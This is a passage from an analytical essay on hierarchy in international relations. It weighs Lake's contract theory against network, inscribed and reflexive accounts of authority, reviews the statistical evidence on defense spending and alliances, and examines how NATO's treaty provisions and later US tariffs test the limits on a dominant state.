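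Lake's two-group model also simplifies the Middle East. In *Of Empires and Citizens* (2012), the political scientist Amaney Jamal argued that many people in Jordan and Kuwait supported their monarchs because free elections might bring anti-American Islamists to power and lose the country its American benefits. Unlike the ruler's allies in Lake's model, these citizens do not share the ruler's preferences, but they are not simply opponents either, since they tolerate autocracy to avoid punishment from Washington.

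### The people in between

The United States can choose a group that shares its preferences but lacks the authority to make people obey. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Pentagon officials favored Ahmed Chalabi, an exile who shared many of their goals. His list won no seats in the parliamentary election of December 2005. Ayatollah Ali al-Sistani, Iraq's leading Shia cleric, refused to meet American officials, but when his followers held mass protests in January 2004 to demand direct elections, the United States dropped its plan to choose a government through local caucuses.

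Paul MacDonald builds his account of hierarchy around people's connections. In *Embedded authority* (2017) he argues that one state rarely rules another through written law. It borrows the authority of people whom the local society already obeys, mostly through informal practices and quiet manipulation. What matters is its position in a network of relationships, which he analyzes with three concepts:

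- Access is a tie to people who have influence of their own.
- Brokerage is a position between groups that have no direct tie to each other.
- Yoking joins separate groups into one arrangement.

His historical material includes British India. The East India Company, a trading company that became a ruler, had few British employees, and most of its large army was Indian, recruited from an existing market in military labor. In Calcutta and Madras its officials depended on local agents, called banians and dubashes, who lent them money, translated for them and knew whom to approach. The Company stationed officials called Residents at the courts of Indian princes, and its treaties often obliged a prince to conduct his diplomacy through them. This gave the Company a broker's advantage, because two neighboring princes bound by such treaties could communicate officially only through the British.

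In January 1798 Sir John Shore, the East India Company's governor-general, removed the ruler of Awadh, a rich state in northern India, and installed the ruler's uncle, who had been living under British protection. The new ruler agreed to pay much more each year for the Company's troops and promised not to deal with foreign powers without its consent. Lake's model describes this well, since a patron replaced one leader with a more cooperative one. MacDonald adds that the Company needed soldiers, lenders and go-betweens who had no particular wish to see Britain rule India.

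MacDonald also points out that Lake, in his earlier work *Entangling Relations*, conceded that voluntarily negotiated hierarchies might be "nearly prohibitive" in cost for dominant states, and ended up stressing coercion by technologically superior ones. MacDonald argues that intermediaries keep the costs of rule manageable without either a negotiated bargain or constant force.

The network account is weak because it often explains failure only afterward. Once an intermediary fails to deliver obedience, an analyst can usually find a tie the intermediary lacked. To avoid this, researchers would have to map the ties beforehand, which is difficult when the practices that matter are informal.

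### Belief before bargain

Some scholars think that exchange is the wrong place to begin. Zürn's chapter *Authority in International Relations* (2023) starts from a paradox, that actors subordinate themselves voluntarily, and sorts the solutions into three kinds of authority:

- Contracted authority rests on a bargain in which subordinates get something for obeying, as in Lake's 2009 theory.
- Inscribed authority rests on roles and beliefs that subordinates acquire before they could bargain about anything.
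- Reflexive authority rests on knowledge. Subordinates recognize the limits of their own judgment and defer to a body they think worth following, but they keep watching it and can change their minds.

Daase, Deitelhoff and Witt, in *The Elephant in the Room of International Relations*, describe a large literature of the second kind. On this view, states are "born into" a world where they are already ranked and where it is already settled which of them count as legitimate members. The sources of the ranking include empire, racism, international law and inequality of wealth. For example, Western powers had imposed treaties on Japan that exempted their citizens from Japanese courts. In the late nineteenth century, Japan rewrote its legal codes on European models until the powers agreed to give up their own courts there, which they did in 1899. Nobody had offered Japan protection in exchange.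 It wanted to count as a civilized country and accepted, at least outwardly, the European standard of what that meant.

Zürn prefers reflexive authority and has international organizations in mind. These organizations make requests instead of giving commands, and governments monitor them closely. For example, in early 2020 the World Health Organization advised against restricting travel from China. Many governments imposed restrictions anyway, but they remained members and followed much of its other guidance.

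Reflexive authority fits a dominant state less well. Díaz's opponents in 1912, for example, were not judging the quality of American advice. *Rule and resistance in global governance* (2020), a response to an earlier book by Zürn, argues more generally that reflexive deference leaves out important forms of subordination. Daase and colleagues also think that contracted authority's emphasis on voluntary and legitimate relations disqualifies it as a general account of rule between states.

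### When the benefits stop

These accounts are easiest to tell apart by what they predict when a dominant state stops delivering.

| Account | What should happen |
| --- | --- |
| Contract with the whole state (Lake, 2009) | The government stops complying, with broad public support, because the country as a whole is now worse off inside the arrangement |
| Indirect rule (Lake, 2024) | The allied group weakens and the opposition reverses its policies, even if the country as a whole still benefits |
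| Networks (MacDonald) | Compliance lasts as long as the intermediaries stay connected, and may collapse suddenly when they find another patron |
| Inscribed authority | Compliance continues for years, because it never depended on the benefits |
| Reflexive authority | Governments notice early, criticize, and disregard particular requests before they reject the authority itself |

The collapse of the Afghan government in 2021 shows how hard it is to use such cases as evidence. As American forces left, provincial commanders surrendered one after another, often after negotiations through local elders, and Kabul fell on August 15. The way the army dissolved closely fits MacDonald's account, and deference to the United States had clearly not become a habit. But the United States stopped supporting the government and the country at the same time, so the case cannot help us choose between Lake's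 earlier and later theories.

Cuba in 1958 gives better evidence of who makes the bargain. In March of that year the United States suspended arms shipments to Fulgencio Batista, the dictator it had supported, who was fighting Fidel Castro's rebels. Cuba kept its other American benefits, including a guaranteed share of the American sugar market at favorable prices. Batista's army became demoralized, he fled on January 1, 1959, and within two years Castro had rejected American authority. If the Cuban nation had made the bargain, those benefits still gave it good reason to keep it. The facts fit indirect rule, in which the arrangement depended on one group and ended when that group fell. However, Castro might have won without the embargo, and his ideology strongly influenced what followed.

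### Repair or retreat?

The 2009 theory could not easily explain why the population of an obedient state might detest the state it obeyed. *Indirect Rule* predicts this wherever the allied group is small. It also keeps the idea of a continuing exchange that either side is free to leave, and Lake can present the older theory as the special case in which the allied group includes most of the country.

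The drawback of this repair is that it changes what is exchanged. In the 2009 account, the dominant state supplied security, protection of property and assurance that promises would be kept, which benefit nearly everyone in a country. In the 2020 model, it helps an allied group against domestic opponents. In the example, the allied group's gain of 0.3 equals the opposition's loss, so apart from any side payment the country as a whole gains nothing from the change in policy. Both groups lose from any move beyond 0.6. But a social contract is supposed to make the people who live under it better off. Lake can restore the mutual gain by adding the benefits of order, as he does in *Legitimating Power*, but he then has to show country by country that those benefits were large enough to reach the opposition.

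The case for calling this a retreat is strongest on legitimacy. Lake defined authority as rightful rule that the ruled accept, and he now says indirect rule through a small group is illegitimate. By his own definition, the United States had little authority over most Nicaraguans under Díaz, because its arrangement was with Díaz, who had power over them. Such an arrangement is closer to what critics such as Lanoszka call domination than the word "authority" suggests.

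Fordham finds the book persuasive, but thinks its case studies show other processes at work as well. He also thinks it leaves much of the variation unexplained, including why resistance to American power takes such different forms. Sandino took up arms and Schumacher ran for office, but in Lake's model both are opponents at the same end of the line.

The contract still roughly describes Western Europe, because the public could vote the allied group out and, when it did, the new government kept the bargain. The evidence from Central America and the Caribbean needs to be reinterpreted. Lake used the quick declarations of war in December 1941 to show that subordinate states felt a duty to follow the United States. But at least five of the nine republics were dictatorships: the Dominican Republic, El Salvador, Guatemala, Honduras and Nicaragua. The declarations show what Rafael Trujillo and Anastasio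 Somoza thought they owed Washington, or needed from it, but reveal very little about what Dominicans and Nicaraguans thought.

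## Do both sides deliver what the contract says?

A few declarations of war by dictators could not settle whether the exchange is real, and Lake's case does not depend on them. If states give up part of their sovereignty for protection, the effects should appear in the budgets, trade and alliances of many countries over many years. He draws four predictions from the theory:

- Subordinate states spend a smaller share of their income on defense.
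- They are more open to trade, especially with other subordinates of the same dominant state.
- The dominant state is more likely to help a state in a crisis, the more subordinate that state is.
- Subordinates are more likely to join the dominant state's wars, even when they have no immediate interest in them.

Only the prediction about wars concerns obedience. The others concern benefits, and a state could enjoy all of them without obeying anyone.

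### Scoring subordination

Lake scored countries' subordination to the United States for each year from 1950 to 2000, using four indicators. For security, he counted American troops in a country relative to its population, and the country's outside allies, meaning those that were not also American allies. On alliances, an American ally scored 1 if it had no outside allies and 1/2 if it had one, and a country with no American alliance scored 0. For economics, he ranked exchange rates on a four-step scale, from floating freely to using the dollar or tying the currency rigidly to it, and measured each country's trade with the United States as a share of its income, minus its trade shares with the other permanent members of the United Nations Security Council. He scaled each indicator so that the highest country in 1995 scored 1, added the two security indicators together and the two economic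 indicators together, and scaled both sums in the same way. In 1995 Panama was the most subordinate country in security and Canada in economics.

These indicators measure dependence, so Lake needs a further argument to get from dependence to authority. He reasons that governments could look for other allies and trading partners, so a government that fails to do so over the long term tacitly accepts American influence. But Canada shows that a country can fail to diversify without accepting American influence. In 1972 its government adopted the Third Option, a policy of reducing dependence on the United States. By the 1990s the American share of Canadian exports was higher than when the policy began, because Canada still had a very large economy next door and no comparable market nearby.

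The security score has a similar weakness. Panama scored 1 on both indicators in 1995, so an American ally with no outside allies and almost no American troops gets about half of Panama's total. Mexico was such an ally through the 1947 defense treaty of the American states, yet it opposed the Dominican intervention and never broke relations with Havana. The score can also be too low. Lake concedes that Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Israel, which are American allies only in practice, get 0 on alliances.

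### What Lake found

Lake tested defense spending first, in 2007. He compared countries at different levels of hierarchy and found that subordinates spent significantly less on defense relative to their gross domestic product (GDP). A chapter of online teaching notes, *Rules and Enforcement*, repeats the test on his data and estimates the size of the effect. Instead of Lake's linear regression, the notes use a Poisson model, which is better suited to spending figures that cluster at low values with a few very high ones. They control for a country's income per person, level of democracy, military capabilities, other alliances and whether it was in a military dispute that year.

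The coefficient on security hierarchy is −1.46, with a standard error of 0.50. In this kind of model, a one-point rise in the score multiplies expected spending by e^(−1.46), or about 0.23. The table applies that figure to three scores.

| Security score | Who gets it | Expected defense share of GDP, relative to a score of 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | A country with no American alliance or troops | 100 percent |
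| 0.5 | An ally with no outside allies and almost no American troops | 48 percent |
| 1 | Panama in 1995 | 23 percent |

This is a large effect, but the estimate is imprecise. Given the standard error, spending at a score of 0.5 could be about 21 to 71 percent lower. For comparison, being in a military dispute roughly doubles expected spending in the same model.

Economic hierarchy had no detectable effect on defense spending, either in Lake's analysis or in the notes. According to the notes, Lake suggests that he may have measured economic hierarchy badly, or that economic subordination does not guarantee American protection. If the second explanation is right, the null result does little damage to the theory, because a country that adopts the dollar gets stable money, which gives it no reason to cut defense spending. If he measured economic hierarchy badly, his other results that rely on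 the same measure are also in doubt.

Lake's *Data* page sorts the data he used for his 2009 book into country-years, crises, pairs of countries and war coalitions. His article of the same year reports that all four predictions held. It gives the direction of the effects but not their size.

The trade result needs care because trade with the United States is one of the indicators of economic hierarchy. Using that indicator to explain a country's total trade partly compares trade with itself. The security score does not have this problem. A finding that countries under the same protector trade more with each other is also more informative, because their trade with each other is not part of the index.

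The result on crises is Lake's best evidence that the United States keeps its side of the bargain. But the troops that raise a country's score can also cause the United States to help it. An attack on a country with an American garrison may kill Americans in the first hours, which makes it much harder for Washington to stay out. The United States also tends to station troops in places it has already decided to defend, so that decision may explain both the troops and the help.

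Lake often illustrates the result on wars with the two world wars, but his measures begin in 1950, and the evidence from wars since then is more mixed. Colombia was the only Latin American country that sent troops to Korea. Britain hosted many American troops but refused President Johnson's requests to send even a small force to Vietnam. South Korea sent about 50,000 men at the peak, but in 1966 the United States promised to equip them, pay for the deployment and give South Korean companies contracts. This was an exchange, but the two governments bargained over this specific deployment. If South Korea had considered itself bound to follow, the United States would presumably not have had to offer so much.

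### Free riding, selection and geography

Smaller states in an ordinary alliance could spend little on defense even if no state has authority over them. In 1966 the economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser argued that when allies produce security that all of them enjoy, the largest ally values it most and pays a disproportionate share. The smaller allies can then free ride, spending less because they are protected anyway.

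Lake, by contrast, calls lower defense spending a key benefit for which states give up some of their sovereignty. But American officials have generally treated it as a failure to pay. Lake himself describes how the United States insisted on Article 3 of the North Atlantic Treaty, which commits members to "continuous and effective self-help and mutual aid." NATO's Annual Review then required governments to explain publicly why they had missed their defense targets. Lanoszka recounts in *Do Allies Really Free Ride* that accusations of free riding were common in congressional debates by the late 1980s, though NATO had no precise standard until 2006, when members pledged to spend 2 percent of GDP on defense. In June 2025, under pressure from President Trump, they agreed to aim for 5 percent by 2035, including spending on related infrastructure.

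Low defense spending by subordinates is a poor test of the contract, because an analyst could count it as a benefit of hierarchy or, if the dominant state has ordered them to spend more, as disobedience. Whether subordinates join the dominant state's wars is a better test for distinguishing hierarchy from free riding. A subordinate that owes compliance has a reason to send soldiers to a distant war that its protector will fight regardless, but a free rider does not.

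Lanoszka doubts that allies free ride as much as their critics claim. He points out that leaving core security interests to another state contradicts a basic assumption of the field, that states under anarchy should look after themselves. Lake disputes that assumption, so it is not a secure reason to doubt the statistics. If allies really do entrust their defense to the United States, Lake's theory can readily explain this, unlike Waltz's.

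Selection is harder to deal with, because countries do not become subordinate at random. Some need little defense whoever protects them. Mexico has spent around half a percent of GDP on its armed forces for much of its recent history. It has no hostile neighbor, and no distant power could invade it without alarming the United States, so it would probably have spent very little even if it had never joined a treaty. Selection can also hide an effect. South Korea hosts American troops because North Korea threatens it, and it spends heavily on defense for the same reason. If we compared it with a peaceful country that has no American troops, hierarchy would seem to raise defense spending. We would need to compare South Korea's spending with what it would have spent without the Americans, which is almost certainly more.

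Geography is the most serious problem for Lake's results. In the models behind all four findings, hierarchy typically loses its statistical significance once Lake adds variables for region.

Suppose, for example, that every country in the Americas scores 0.5 on hierarchy and spends 1.5 percent of GDP on defense, while every country in the Middle East scores 0 and spends 8 percent. A regression without regional variables will attribute the whole difference to hierarchy. A regression with them compares Honduras only with other countries in the Americas, which all have the same score, so we can't tell from the data whether hierarchy matters. Lake's real scores are not quite this uniform, but nearly all countries in the Americas and Western Europe had the maximum score on alliances in 1995.

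Lake's explanation is that the effects of hierarchy and region are hard to separate. That alone would make the coefficients on hierarchy much less precise when the regional variables are added, but leave them about the same size. Lake says in a footnote, however, that the regional variables absorb much of the effect of hierarchy, which suggests that the coefficients also shrink. They could shrink because hierarchy makes whole regions safer, as Lake argues, or because those regions are peaceful for other reasons. The footnote does not give the size of the remaining coefficients.

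Following countries over time would help, because a country's region stays fixed while its relationship with the United States can change. New Zealand lost its American guarantee in 1986, and by the mid-1990s its defense spending had fallen as a share of national income. This goes against the prediction, although the end of the Cold War and a weak budget also pushed spending down. A proper test would need many such breaks, in countries that faced a real threat at the time.

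### Tests by other researchers

Some later work supports Lake's findings on defense, with important exceptions. Allen, Flynn and VanDusky-Allen (2015), in *Regions of Hierarchy and Security*, used American troop deployments from 1950 to 2005 as a proxy for hierarchy. They estimated separate models for NATO members, other American allies and countries not allied with the United States. They also counted troops in the surrounding region, which Lake's country-by-country tests had left out.

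They found that most countries with American troops spend less on defense, but only when their neighbors also host American troops. A country that hosts few troops while its neighbors host many spends more. This counts against Lake's claim that order spills over borders, since a country that felt safer because of troops next door should spend less. Some governments may instead see the troops as a threat, as Iran's does after decades with large American forces near its borders. Another possible explanation is that the United States sends troops to dangerous regions, where every country has reason to arm.

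NATO is the other exception. In earlier work, the same researchers found that NATO members spend more on defense when the United States stations more troops on their territory, and that this continued after the Cold War. They think these countries are strong enough to produce security alongside the United States instead of buying it. This is a problem for the contractual view as a whole, because the spending prediction fails in Western Europe, where the case for consent is strongest. The prediction does better among weaker allies, some of which were dictatorships or could not safely refuse. The data therefore do not show the same bargain everywhere.

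*Rules and Enforcement* uses Lake's data to study a different outcome, whether a country starts a military dispute. Countries with higher security scores start fewer disputes. The predicted chance of starting one in a given year is as high as 8 percent at the bottom of the scale and, according to the notes, below 1 percent for scores between 2 and 3. But no country scored above 1 in 1995, and at a score of 1 the coefficient implies a chance of about 3 percent. The result supports Lake, although it relies on his own measures and the model doesn't control for region.

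Beardsley, Liu and colleagues (2020) ran a more independent test, without Lake's scores, in *Hierarchy and the Provision of Order in International Politics*. They studied transfers of heavy weapons from 1960 to 1999, using an algorithm to divide the world into communities whose members trade far more arms with one another than with outsiders. Governments buy weapons in bursts and then buy nothing for years, so the algorithm links the years together to avoid treating a quiet spell as the end of a relationship. They ran it 100 times at each setting and put two states in the same community if more than half the runs grouped them together. A community counted as hierarchical if a few states were much more central to its trade than the rest.

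States in the same arms-trade community fought each other less, and the effect came from the hierarchical communities. This supports Lake's claim that hierarchy makes regions more peaceful. The evidence covers the whole arms trade, while his own measures cover only the United States. The method also detects relationships that his treaty-based score misses. In 1999, for example, the US community included Egypt and Saudi Arabia, neither of which had a formal alliance with the United States.

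However, Beardsley and colleagues' explanation for this peace does not require a sense of duty. An air force that buys American fighters needs American spare parts, missiles and training, and changing suppliers would mean replacing almost everything. The supplier can use this dependence to restrain the buyer. Since their 1979 peace treaty, Egypt and Israel have both spent large amounts of American military aid on American weapons, and either would risk losing a great deal by attacking the other. Beardsley and colleagues see their view of hierarchy as close to Lake's and accept that subordinates benefit. But they measure unequal trade, which a supplier could use to put pressure on its customers whether or not they think it has a right to command them.

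Gannon and Kent (2021), in *Keeping Your Friends Close, but Acquaintances Closer*, studied how countries followed the United States into war by comparing the troops they sent to Afghanistan between 2001 and 2014. The states most likely to commit a large share of their forces were those whose relationship with the United States fell short of its potential. Gannon and Kent interpret the troops as a costly signal from governments that wanted a closer relationship. Georgia, for example, was outside NATO and hoped to join, and by 2013 it had about 1,500 soldiers in Afghanistan, more than any other non-member.

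Lake could answer that he predicts which states will join a war, not how much they will contribute, and that the most subordinate states may still join more often. But the finding weakens the inference that states join out of duty. Georgia had no guarantee from the United States to repay and was trying to earn one.

### Compliance and belief

Together, these results make it likely that the United States protects the states that depend on it and that many of them adjust their defense plans to that protection. They do not show that those states think American commands are rightful. A government may comply because it fears punishment, benefits from complying, or believes it ought to, and Lake's four findings are consistent with any of these motives. Fear is hard to rule out because, as Goodhart (2021) observes in a study of how hegemons and empires try to build legitimacy, coercion is always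 present, even if only in the background.

More data of the same kind would not solve this, because Lake's measures assume that subordinates see American authority as legitimate, which the theory needs to demonstrate. He treats American troops as authoritative to the extent that the host accepts them, and lasting dependence as a sign that the subordinate finds American influence legitimate. If those assumptions are wrong, the scores measure only dependence, but the regressions would come out the same.

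Better evidence would come from cases where duty and advantage conflict, including the reasons governments give when they refuse. People who accept a rule but break it usually make excuses or ask for an exception, while people who reject the rule deny that they owe anything. On March 1, 2003, Turkey's parliament failed to approve the passage of American troops for the invasion of Iraq, although Washington had offered billions of dollars in aid. Two months later Paul Wolfowitz, the American deputy secretary of defense, suggested that Turkey should admit it had made a mistake. His remark makes sense only if Turkey had owed the United States its help. Prime Minister Recep Tayyip Erdoğan replied that Turkey had made no mistake. Turkey was a NATO member and had hosted American forces for half a century, so it was a subordinate by Lake's measures, but its government recognized no duty to obey this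 command.

Public statements can be insincere, so private records would be better evidence. Cabinet minutes would strongly support Lake if they showed ministers agreeing to a burdensome American request because they believed their country was obliged to, while expecting neither reward nor penalty. Minutes that dealt only with aid and the risk of retaliation would count against him. Reactions to punishment are also informative. When the dominant state disciplines a member, governments with no stake in the dispute may say that the member deserved it, or they may keep quiet.

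Researchers could survey the citizens on whom Lake's theory ultimately depends. They could ask some respondents whether their government should grant a request from the United States even if their country would lose by it, and ask others about the same request from an equally powerful state with no special relationship to their country. If respondents were more willing to grant the American request, even when researchers held expected benefits and penalties constant, that would be evidence of authority.

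A country's own institutions sometimes limit the support it can give a dominant state. Costa Rica, which has relied on regional security since it abolished its army, let the United States list it among the supporters of the Iraq war in 2003. After several citizens and public bodies challenged the decision, the Constitutional Court ruled in September 2004 that the government's support violated the constitution and the country's commitments to peace. It ordered the government to have Costa Rica removed from the list.

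## What holds the dominant state to its side?

In 2004 Costa Rica's judges made their own government respect the country's constitution, but no court can force a dominant state to keep its promises to a subordinate. In June 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming the Contra rebels and mining Nicaragua's harbors. The United States had already left the proceedings and ended its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction, and it then vetoed Security Council resolutions urging it to comply. If a dominant state keeps its promises, it must have some reason other than court enforcement.

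### A price that can rise

A subordinate state has the most bargaining power before it joins. In the worked example, it received order worth 12, ceded rights worth 5, and could have had 4 by staying out. Suppose that after ten years of protection it has a small army and an economy built around the dominant state's market, so leaving would give it only 1. It would then cede rights worth up to 11 rather than leave. If it ceded all 11, it would keep 1, which is less than the 4 it would have had if it had never joined. This is the hold-up problem again, with the subordinate now in the position of the pipeline's owner.

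The dominant state can also fail to supply what it promised. At the Paris peace conference of 1919, France gave up its demand to separate the Rhineland from Germany in return for a promise from President Woodrow Wilson and the British prime minister, David Lloyd George, to defend France against a German attack. The United States Senate never approved the American guarantee, and the British one, which depended on it, lapsed.

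A government that expects the dominant state to break its side of the contract may refuse to join, or may join but keep a large army, which wastes much of the saving that made cooperation attractive. The dominant state loses too, because it gets less compliance than a trusted partner would. It therefore has a reason to limit itself, if others can see the limits and believe in them.

### Institutions and voice

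In *After Victory*, Ikenberry compared the settlements that followed the wars ending in 1815, 1918 and 1945. He argued that a state much stronger than the rest after a great war can dominate them, withdraw, or build an order with agreed limits on power. It knows that its lead will shrink, and the weaker states fear that it will exploit or abandon them. The two sides can therefore make a deal in which the leading state uses less of its power now and the others accept rules that will still suit it when it is weaker. Ikenberry expects this to work best when the leading state is a democracy, since outsiders can watch it make decisions and its promises are less likely to depend on one ruler.

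Institutions are supposed to make the trade credible by binding the leading state. Leaving an organization takes time and happens in public, and the officers, diplomats and companies that have built careers and businesses around it resist its collapse. Institutions also give weaker members regular chances to object before the leading state makes up its mind.

An episode from the Korean War shows that voice can get an ally a hearing without giving it a veto. On November 30, 1950, President Harry Truman told reporters that the use of the atomic bomb in Korea was under active consideration. Within days, Prime Minister Clement Attlee of Britain flew to Washington and met with Truman, access that few governments could have had. Truman told him privately that he would not use the bomb without consulting Britain, but Truman's advisers objected, and the published statement recorded only that he wanted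 to keep Attlee informed.

Voice also depends on the ability to leave. *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, explained how members respond when an organization declines. International Policy Digest applies his argument to American alliances and suggests that the allies best able to influence Washington, such as the European Union, Canada, Japan and South Korea, are also the best able to build alternatives. Washington should expect to lose these allies if it stops listening to them.

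In *Dominance and subordination in world politics*, Lake (2014) accepts Ikenberry's point that the postwar order joined American power to liberal ideals, but he holds that norms and ideals follow from transfers of authority and make them easier, without being the main cause. If Ikenberry is right, an American government that rejected liberal ideals would remove one of the order's main supports, whereas on Lake's account the order could survive such a government as long as the exchange still benefited both sides.

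### Approval from other states

A dominant state can ask a group of other states to approve what it plans to do. The political scientist Alexander Thompson explained in *Channels of Power* (2009) why this reassures people. Going through the United Nations Security Council takes time and forces a powerful state to compromise on its aims. A government with unlimited ambitions would be unwilling to accept the delay and compromise, so other governments can infer that one that does accept them probably wants something limited.

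The two Iraq wars suggest that going without Security Council approval makes a war more expensive for the dominant state but does not prevent it. In November 1990 the Council authorized force to expel Iraq from Kuwait, and other countries then paid about $54 billion of the war's $61 billion cost. In March 2003 the United States could not find enough votes for a resolution, withdrew its draft and invaded anyway. American taxpayers paid nearly all of a much larger bill.

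The threat of losing approval deters a dominant state only if its government wants the money, troops and goodwill that approval brings. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that the second Trump administration has left or cut support for multiple international organizations, treaties and initiatives, and has rejected any international legal limits on American use of force, most obviously in Iran.

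### Open politics at home

Foreign governments can follow American debates in the newspapers, lobby members of Congress and wait for the next election. The division of power between the president and Congress also slows some changes. In December 2023, Congress barred any president from withdrawing from NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Two years later it restricted cuts that would take American forces in Europe below 76,000 for more than 45 days.

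Under these laws, Congress can stop a president from withdrawing from the treaty, but it cannot make him order troops to fight, and he can quickly weaken the guarantee by publicly doubting whether he would. Congress may also want to do less than the president. In May 1971 Senator Mike Mansfield proposed halving the American force in Europe. The Senate defeated the proposal 61 to 36, after the Nixon administration had enlisted former secretaries of state and NATO commanders to oppose it.

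Elections can also bring to power a government that does not want the old bargain. The political scientist Paul Musgrave argues in *Dual Collapse* that Trump could have done everything he has done to American foreign relations through democratic procedures, apart from some points of process. He adds that an authoritarian leader might have had good reason to preserve American leadership, since it offered more to skim. If he is right, open politics lets allies see a broken promise coming but does little to prevent it.

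### Reputation among the others

A dominant state with many subordinates has more to lose by cheating one of them if the others react. In the worked example, it had one subordinate and could gain 3 a year by delivering or 6 once by cheating, so it kept its side only if *d*, the weight it gave to next year's gains, was at least 1/2. Now suppose it has twenty subordinates on the same terms.

| Whom it cheats | Who leaves | Extra gain this year | Loss in each later year | Lowest *d* at which it keeps its side |
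| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One subordinate | Only that one | 3 | 3 | 1/2 |
| One subordinate | All twenty | 3 | 60 | 1/21 |
| All twenty | All twenty | 60 | 60 | 1/2 |

If mistreating one subordinate state would lead the others to leave in sympathy, even a very impatient government has reason to keep its promises to each of them. But reputation gives no extra protection when the dominant state changes its terms for all of them at once, because no unaffected states remain to leave in sympathy. The size of an alliance therefore restrains a leader who wants to bully one member much more than a leader who wants to change the terms for every member.

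The other subordinates must also be willing to act together. A medieval city could rob one foreign merchant and keep the business of the rest. The merchant towns of northern Germany solved this problem by organizing. In 1358 they embargoed Flanders, where Bruges was their main market, and by 1360 they had won wider privileges there. States usually find it harder to act together, because each hopes for a private exemption.

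### What the dominant state needs

A dominant state may also restrain itself because it needs what subordinates provide, such as airfields, votes and soldiers. Stephen Walt (2026) argues in *The Predatory Hegemon* that no leader can extract concessions indefinitely by threatening to withdraw protection. If he keeps making the threat without carrying it out, allies stop believing him, and if he does withdraw, he loses the leverage that protection gave him.

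A dominant state's need for help from its subordinates varies with its leader's estimate of that need. During the war with Iran in 2026, European leaders initially declined to help the United States reopen the Strait of Hormuz. *The United States Is No Longer the Leader of the Free World*, a New York Times opinion essay, quotes Trump's response: "We don't need anybody." He had asked for their help first, which suggests he thought it had some value.

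### How NATO's founders divided the limits

The governments that created NATO used nearly all of these restraints, and each tried to bind the others more tightly than itself. The Western Europeans wanted the United States to promise to fight if the Soviet Union attacked them. Article 5 of the treaty, signed on April 4, 1949, declares that an attack on one member is an attack on all, but it lets each member take "such action as it deems necessary." U.S. senators had insisted on this freedom. Article 11 adds that members will carry out the treaty according to their own constitutional processes, which preserved Congress's role in deciding on war.

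Article 3 of the North Atlantic Treaty limited the Europeans by requiring "self-help," which meant that the allies had to rebuild their own forces. It also called for "mutual aid," which gave Truman an argument for sending them weapons. He submitted his request to Congress on July 25, 1949, the day he signed the treaty's ratification. Both terms came from a resolution that the Senate had passed in June 1948, before serious negotiations began. When a senator asked whether the United States would also have to send large numbers of troops, Secretary of State Dean Acheson answered with "a clear and absolute 'No.'"

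The Mutual Defense Assistance Act, which Truman signed on October 6, 1949, gave the North Atlantic allies $1 billion in military aid. It held back $900 million until the president had approved a joint plan for defending the area, so that no ally could spend the money on a strategy of its own. Each recipient also had to sign an agreement to assist the United States in return, and American officials linked the aid to requests for bases and transit rights. The allies could refuse some of these requests. Norway had told Moscow earlier that year that it would not accept foreign bases unless it was attacked or threatened, and Denmark later took a similar position on its European territory, but both still received American arms.

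Denmark made an exception for Greenland. Under an agreement of April 1951, the United States could build and run bases in agreed parts of the island for as long as the North Atlantic Treaty lasted. Denmark kept its sovereignty. In the language of incomplete contract theory, the United States gained wide use rights and Denmark kept the control rights.

The Korean War, which began in June 1950, made an attack on Western Europe seem more likely. That September, Acheson offered the allies an American supreme commander and more American troops if they accepted West German soldiers. France, which Germany had occupied until 1944, refused to accept German divisions and proposed a European army instead. In December the allies agreed to set up a joint force and asked Truman to choose its commander, and he appointed General Dwight Eisenhower.

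Having an American commander limited both the United States and its allies. Allied governments placed their divisions under a foreign general, although each still decided which troops to assign him. The allies wanted him because the United States could hardly stay out of a war that its most famous soldier was losing. Truman also planned to send four more divisions. After a three-month debate, the Senate endorsed the plan in April 1951 but declared that he should not send further ground troops without congressional approval.

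The United States had now done its part under Acheson's offer, but West Germany still had no soldiers. American officials pressed France to ratify the treaty for a European army, and in December 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles warned that failure to ratify it would force an "agonizing reappraisal" of American policy. The French National Assembly rejected the treaty in August 1954. The Americans stayed in Europe despite the threat, as Walt's argument about withdrawal would predict.

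The governments agreed that October that West Germany would join NATO, place its armed forces under the supreme commander and renounce making nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on its territory. Britain promised to keep four divisions on the continent, and the United States gave assurances that its troops would remain. France could accept a German army because American and British soldiers would be stationed alongside it. West Germany joined NATO in May 1955.

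| Provision | Limit on the United States | Limit on the European allies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 3, 1949 | Must give "mutual aid," in a form it chooses | Must rearm themselves |
| Articles 5 and 11, 1949 | Must treat an attack on them as an attack on itself, but chooses its response | The same |
| Aid law, 1949 | Must supply the arms once the allies meet the conditions | Must agree on a joint plan and assist the United States in return, which opened talks on bases |
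| Supreme commander, from 1950 | Its own general and troops would be in the first battle | Their assigned forces serve under an American |
| Settlement of 1954 | Gives a political assurance that its troops will stay | West Germany accepts limits on its weapons and command; France accepts German rearmament |

The North Atlantic Treaty limited the United States very little. Most of the American commitment consisted of soldiers, whom no article required the United States to send and any president could bring home. Eisenhower wrote in 1951 that if American troops had not returned within ten years, the project would have failed. They stayed for decades because successive governments judged leaving worse than staying. Ikenberry can point out that NATO's headquarters, plans and shared command helped to produce that judgment, though his critics can reply that the Soviet Union produced it.

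### Tariffs and defense money since January 2025

The second Trump administration has tested these restraints harder than any other American government since 1949. On February 1, 2025, Trump ordered tariffs of 25 percent on most goods from Canada and Mexico, citing migration and fentanyl smuggling, although he had negotiated a free trade agreement with both countries in his first term. After delays, he exempted goods that met the agreement's rules. On April 2 he announced tariffs on nearly every country, including 20 percent on the European Union and 24 percent on Japan, and a week later he suspended the higher rates to allow time for talks.

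Trump raised tariffs on almost every country at once, and reputation restrains a dominant state least in that situation. The subordinate states mostly bargained alone. Japan agreed in July 2025 to a 15 percent tariff and promised to invest $550 billion in the United States. Days later, the European Union accepted 15 percent on most of its exports and agreed to remove its own tariffs on American industrial goods. According to Walt, European leaders accepted these terms hoping that Trump would keep supporting Ukraine. Walt also doubts that the Japanese and South Korean investments, which the two governments can spread over many years, will ever be made in full.

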